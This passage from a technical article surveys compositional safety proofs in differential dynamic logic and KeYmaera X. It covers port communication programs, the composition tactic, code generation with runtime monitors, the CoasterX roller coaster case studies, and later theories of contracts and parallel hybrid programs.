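The drawback is a delay of one cycle. In the cruise control, the actuator would now always use the target from the previous cycle, whereas in 2016 it did so only when it ran first. A design that needs the newest target would have to put both decisions in one component.

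### Communication programs and measurement error

In the 2016 method, a noisy sensor usually needed a component of its own. In the 2018 version, every connection has a small communication program, which the engineer chooses. For the obstacle's position, the three programs in the article look like this:

| Connection | Program | Communication guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transfer | seen := place | seen = place |
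| Bounded error | λ := ∗; ?(−Λ ≤ λ ≤ Λ); seen := place + λ | seen = place + λ, with λ between −Λ and Λ |
| Unit conversion | seen := place · U | seen = place · U |

With U = 0.3048, the last program converts feet to metres, so a sensor that measures in feet can provide input to a controller that calculates in metres.

Engineers can write other programs, but each may change only the input port and its own local variables. These programs cannot contain differential equations, because time passes only in the plants. Müller and colleagues describe a delay as an error that grows with speed and lag, but they give no program for it.

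The engineer has to prove that the communication guarantee is true after every run of the program, and that the program can always run to the end. Without the second proof, a connection with a test that can never pass would satisfy every safety claim.

If the robot measures the obstacle's position with an error of up to Λ, the compatibility check fails. The obstacle's contract guarantees that its position changes by at most S · (t − t⁻), and the robot's contract assumes the same limit for its readings. But if one reading is Λ too low and the next is Λ too high, the readings differ by 2Λ more than the positions do. With S = 1 metre per second, the obstacle moves at most 0.5 metres in half a second, but with Λ = 0.1 metres the readings can differ by 0.7 metres.

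Müller and colleagues respond by adding 2Λ to the change that the robot's input assumption allows. The robot's old driving rule is too weak for this looser assumption, so an engineer has to revise the controller and prove its contract again. The proofs for the obstacle and the remote control remain valid.

The article doesn't work out the new rule, but we can estimate how much the required gap grows using the numbers from the 2017 example. With exact readings, the robot drove only if the gap exceeded 1.5 metres. With inexact readings, the threshold rises to 1.8 metres. A threshold of 1.7 metres would keep the next reading ahead of the robot, but the contract has to keep that reading more than 0.1 metres ahead, because an obstacle at the robot's own position can produce a reading 0.1 metres ahead of it.

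A direct argument about the true position shows that 1.6 metres is enough, because the measured gap is at most 0.1 metres too large and the true gap shrinks by at most 1.5 metres. The extra 0.2 metres come from stating the contract in terms of successive readings. A more careful contract might avoid some of that extra distance.

### How the tactic builds the proof

The tactic starts from the stored proofs of the components, the communication guarantees and the compatibility checks. KeYmaera X can use a stored proof to close a goal only if the goal matches the proved formula symbol for symbol. The tactic therefore rewrites the composite's cycle until it is identical to the cycle of a single component.

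It uses this loop invariant for the composite:

invariant₁ ∧ invariant₂ ∧ communication guarantee

The first two parts come from the components' own proofs, so nobody has to find a new invariant for the whole system. Those proofs already show that each invariant holds at the start and implies the component's contract. The theorem also requires connected ports to start with matching values, so the communication guarantee holds at the start too. The tactic still has to show that every cycle preserves the combined invariant. For the robot and the remote control, it does this in six steps:

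1. It splits the goal into three: a cycle must preserve the robot's invariant, the remote control's invariant and the communication guarantee. The last goal follows at once, because the communication program runs at the end of every cycle. The next steps deal with the robot's invariant.
2. It reorders the inputs and transfers at the end of the cycle to match their order in the robot's own model.
3. It removes transfers that only supply the other component, along with that component's unconnected inputs. Here there are none, because the robot has no outputs and the remote control has no inputs.
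4. It adds a test to the transfer received := advice. The remote control guarantees that its advice has changed by at most D, so a test for this always succeeds and makes no difference. Compatibility then allows the tactic to replace it with the robot's own input test, which requires "received" to have changed by at most D.
5. It replaces the transfer with received := ∗, an arbitrary value that has to pass this test. If the robot's invariant survives every such value, it also survives the one that the remote control sends.
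6. It drops the remote control's controller, plant and stored values, which no longer affect the robot.

The remaining goal is exactly the cycle from the robot's own proof, so the stored proof closes it. The tactic then repeats the procedure for the remote control's invariant.

Step 4 relies on the remote control's guarantee being true as soon as the motion stops, before any new inputs arrive. In 2017, this was a separate side condition for each component. The 2018 tactic derives it from the component's contract by contradiction. Suppose the guarantee were false when the motion stopped. Reading inputs does not change a component's outputs, so the guarantee would still be false at the end of the cycle. This would contradict the contract. The argument works only if the cycle can always reach its end, so every input test must accept at least one value and every communication program must be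 able to finish.

Müller and colleagues could instead have added the composition theorem to KeYmaera X's trusted core as a new rule. This would have been faster, because the prover could apply the theorem in one step. But the core would have needed a complicated algorithm to check the theorem's conditions, and a mistake in that algorithm could have let the prover accept a false theorem. With the tactic, the existing core checks the conditions as it checks each step of the proof, so the tactic fails if one component writes to another's variables.

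The tactic has to build a new proof for every composite, which took one to five minutes in the four case studies. That seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of leaving the core unchanged.

### From proofs to running code

*A Component-based Hybrid Systems Verification and Implementation Tool in KeYmaera X* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that they presented in 2018. The tool keeps the component models, contracts and proof scripts in one file, passes the finished proofs to the composition tactic, and generates C code from the models.

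The tool generates different code depending on whether the engineer controls the component. For the robot, it translates the controller into a C program. An arbitrary value in the model becomes a sensor reading, and a differential equation becomes a call to the actuators. Where the model allows a choice, the program tries the left-hand option first, and if a test in that option fails, it restores the earlier state and tries the other. Engineers should therefore put the preferred action, such as following the remote control, on the left and the emergency stop on the right.

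Nobody can program the obstacle, so the tool generates a monitor that checks whether the obstacle behaves as its model assumes. A monitor is a formula that compares one state with the next. The robot's controller is simple enough to show what such a formula looks like:

(far ∧ new speed = received) ∨ (¬far ∧ new speed = 0)

Here "far" means the gap is large enough to drive. KeYmaera X derives these formulas from the model by proof, and the safety guarantee applies to the real system as long as the formulas stay true. If a person runs faster than the assumed maximum, the monitor can detect it, but the safety proof no longer covers what happens next. Engineers can also use monitors to guard controllers they don't trust, including ones that use learning.

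The translation to C is systematic but unverified. KeYmaera X proves that trying the options in order is safe, but Müller and colleagues checked the final step into C only by inspection. The models also use exact real numbers, while the C code rounds to floating-point numbers. If the gap is very close to the threshold, a rounding error could make the robot drive when it would stop under the model. For stronger assurance, they recommend VeriPhy, a separate series of tools that produces verified machine code.

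### Roller coasters with up to 56 components

Another group at Carnegie Mellon, which included Platzer, used components to prove much larger models. *CoasterX*, a 2018 paper by Bohrer, Luo and colleagues, describes a program in which a designer draws a roller coaster from straight sections and arcs. The program then writes the dL model and proves limits on the train's speed and acceleration, so the designer doesn't need to know logic.

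These components are pieces of track, and they have no ports. The train is on one section at a time, so the model is a choice inside a loop:

((?on section 1; adjust slope; move) ∪ … ∪ (?on section n; adjust slope; move))∗

The small slope adjustment corrects rounding where two sections meet. The authors proved a general model of a straight section and of four types of arc once, and the software reuses these proofs with the measurements of each section. They tested it on models of five commercial coasters and one that a hobbyist had built:

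| Coaster | Sections | Proof time with reuse (s) | Without reuse (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Thrill Dragster | 8 | 23 | 466 | 20 |
| Paul Gregg's backyard coaster | 12 | 47 | 502 | 11 |
| Lil' Phantom | 22 | 206 | 708 | 3.4 |
| Phantom's Revenge | 42 | 723 | 2,058 | 2.8 |
| El Toro | 53 | 1,517 | 2,467 | 1.6 |
| Steel Phantom | 56 | 1,120 | 3,965 | 3.5 |

The times with reuse evidently leave out the general proofs, which took about 158 seconds in total. With those proofs included, reuse would make proving only Top Thrill Dragster about 2.6 times as fast, not 20 times.

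The benefit shrinks on longer tracks because the software checks each section against the condition for every section, which makes 3,136 cases for 56 sections. Most involve sections that don't touch, and Bohrer and colleagues expect that simple improvements would make these cases quick to check.

The results were precise enough to be useful. The Steel Phantom roller coaster gave riders headaches, and its owners rebuilt it as the gentler Phantom's Revenge. The software proved a limit of 3.55 g of vertical acceleration for Phantom's Revenge, close to the real coaster's 3.5 g, while the model of the old ride reached 6.5 g. The models ignore friction and sideways motion. Ignoring friction makes the upper limits on acceleration more conservative, but it weakens any claim that the train won't get stuck.

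CoasterX shows that reusing component proofs can work for dozens of parts, far more than the two in each of the contract experiments. It also generates the models and proofs automatically, which the contract method leaves largely to engineers. But its parts run one after another, whereas the 2018 contracts cover machines that move at the same time and exchange information. Verifying two trains on one track would need something closer to those contracts.

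### Choosing between controllers and plants

Simon Lunel, Benoît Boyer and Jean-Pierre Talpin had proposed another way to compose components in dL in 2017. Their composite has this form:

(controller₁ ∪ controller₂ ∪ {plant₁, plant₂})∗

In each round, either one controller runs or both plants move. The order of these options makes no difference, so the composition is commutative and associative.

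In their 2018 article, Müller and colleagues accepted that this approach suits controllers whose actions can happen in any order, but they objected that users have to model carefully so that components don't interfere and controllers can still run after composition. They also objected that the approach doesn't check that connected ports are compatible. Their most important objection was that it introduces new proof rules, which users have to trust.

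Mitsch then worked with Lunel, Boyer and Talpin on the 2019 version, which addresses part of this criticism. They proved its theorems from the existing axioms of dL, so a tactic could apply them without new trusted rules, but they left the tactic for future work. They also added a compatibility condition, but it applies to whole contracts, not individual ports.

The 2019 version can express timing that the 2018 method cannot handle directly. Each controller has a maximum time between runs, and each plant has a maximum time for which it stays safe without control. In one example, the controllers for two connected water tanks have maximum times of 0.05 and 0.02 seconds between runs. If they share a processor, the limit for both becomes the sum, 0.07 seconds. The tanks stay safe without control for 0.2 and 0.15 seconds, so this limit is short enough. With separate processors, the limit would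 be 0.05 seconds. The 2019 version also lets one controller run several times before another runs, while every controller in the 2018 composition runs once per cycle.

Under the timing rules, a controller's decisions and guarantees can't refer to its own time limit, because that limit changes when controllers share a processor. The remote-controlled robot breaks this rule, since it uses the longest time between controller runs to decide whether the gap is safe. The 2018 method handles that robot without difficulty.

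An engineer using the 2019 method must also supply the formula that links measured values to true ones. For a water tank, for example, the formula is that the true level equals the last measured level plus the net inflow since then. The 2018 tactic does not need this formula, because it uses the communication guarantee and the invariants from the component proofs.

### Building contracts or parallelism into the theory

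In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) started from contracts. They wrote that Lunel's and Müller's methods both treat components as "a design pattern on hybrid programs", with contracts added around them. In other words, dL has no concept of a component, so the methods work only for programs that follow a prescribed form. The description is fair, but they do not argue that this makes either method unsound or less useful.

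Their alternative defines a contract as a pair of sets, the states in which its assumption holds and the states in which its guarantee holds. A component satisfies the contract if each of its states either violates the assumption or meets the guarantee. This lets engineers calculate with contracts before anyone has built a component, for example by combining a contract about speed with one about correctness, or by showing that one contract is stricter than another and can replace it. The 2018 method checks whether a particular component meets its contract and whether connected ports match, but it has no such operations on contracts.

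Kastenbaum and colleagues verified their theory in the proof assistant Coq, but they applied it only to a simple propositional logic. They planned to apply it to dL later, so it cannot yet be used to prove anything about a moving robot. Combining two contracts can also produce one that no component could satisfy, and the engineer gets no warning.

*Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) extends dL with an operator α ∥ β that runs two programs in parallel, and with commands for sending and receiving messages. The continuous motions of both programs always last equally long, so the programs stay synchronized without the shared clock that the 2017 contracts needed.

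Messages pass only when the sender and receiver are both ready, so two robots could negotiate which goes first. The component contracts cannot express such a negotiation. Programs can also communicate at any point, instead of only at the end of a cycle, and the logic can model lost or delayed messages. Its formulas can refer to the whole history of messages, including the second-to-last value on a channel, while a 2018 contract can refer back only to the previous value at each port.

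The main rule for proofs about parallel programs is short:

[α]ψ → [α ∥ β]ψ

If α alone guarantees ψ, it still does when β runs in parallel, provided β cannot affect whether ψ is true. This single step does much of what the 2018 tactic does when it drops the other component. The logic also includes assumptions about incoming messages and promises about outgoing ones, so components can have contracts without following a fixed program form.

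Brieger and colleagues proved that their rules are complete relative to the logic of differential equations, meaning that the rules can reduce any true statement about a parallel system to facts about differential equations. dL was already known to have this kind of completeness, so adding parallelism preserves it.

As in the 2018 method, parallel programs in the new logic cannot share changeable variables, so one robot still can't push another. The 2018 method has the practical advantage of running in KeYmaera X as it stands, with no axioms beyond those of dL. The new logic adds axioms, so part of the objection to Lunel's original rules applies to it too. But Brieger and colleagues proved the new axioms sound, and a few short axioms are easier to check than a composition rule with many conditions.
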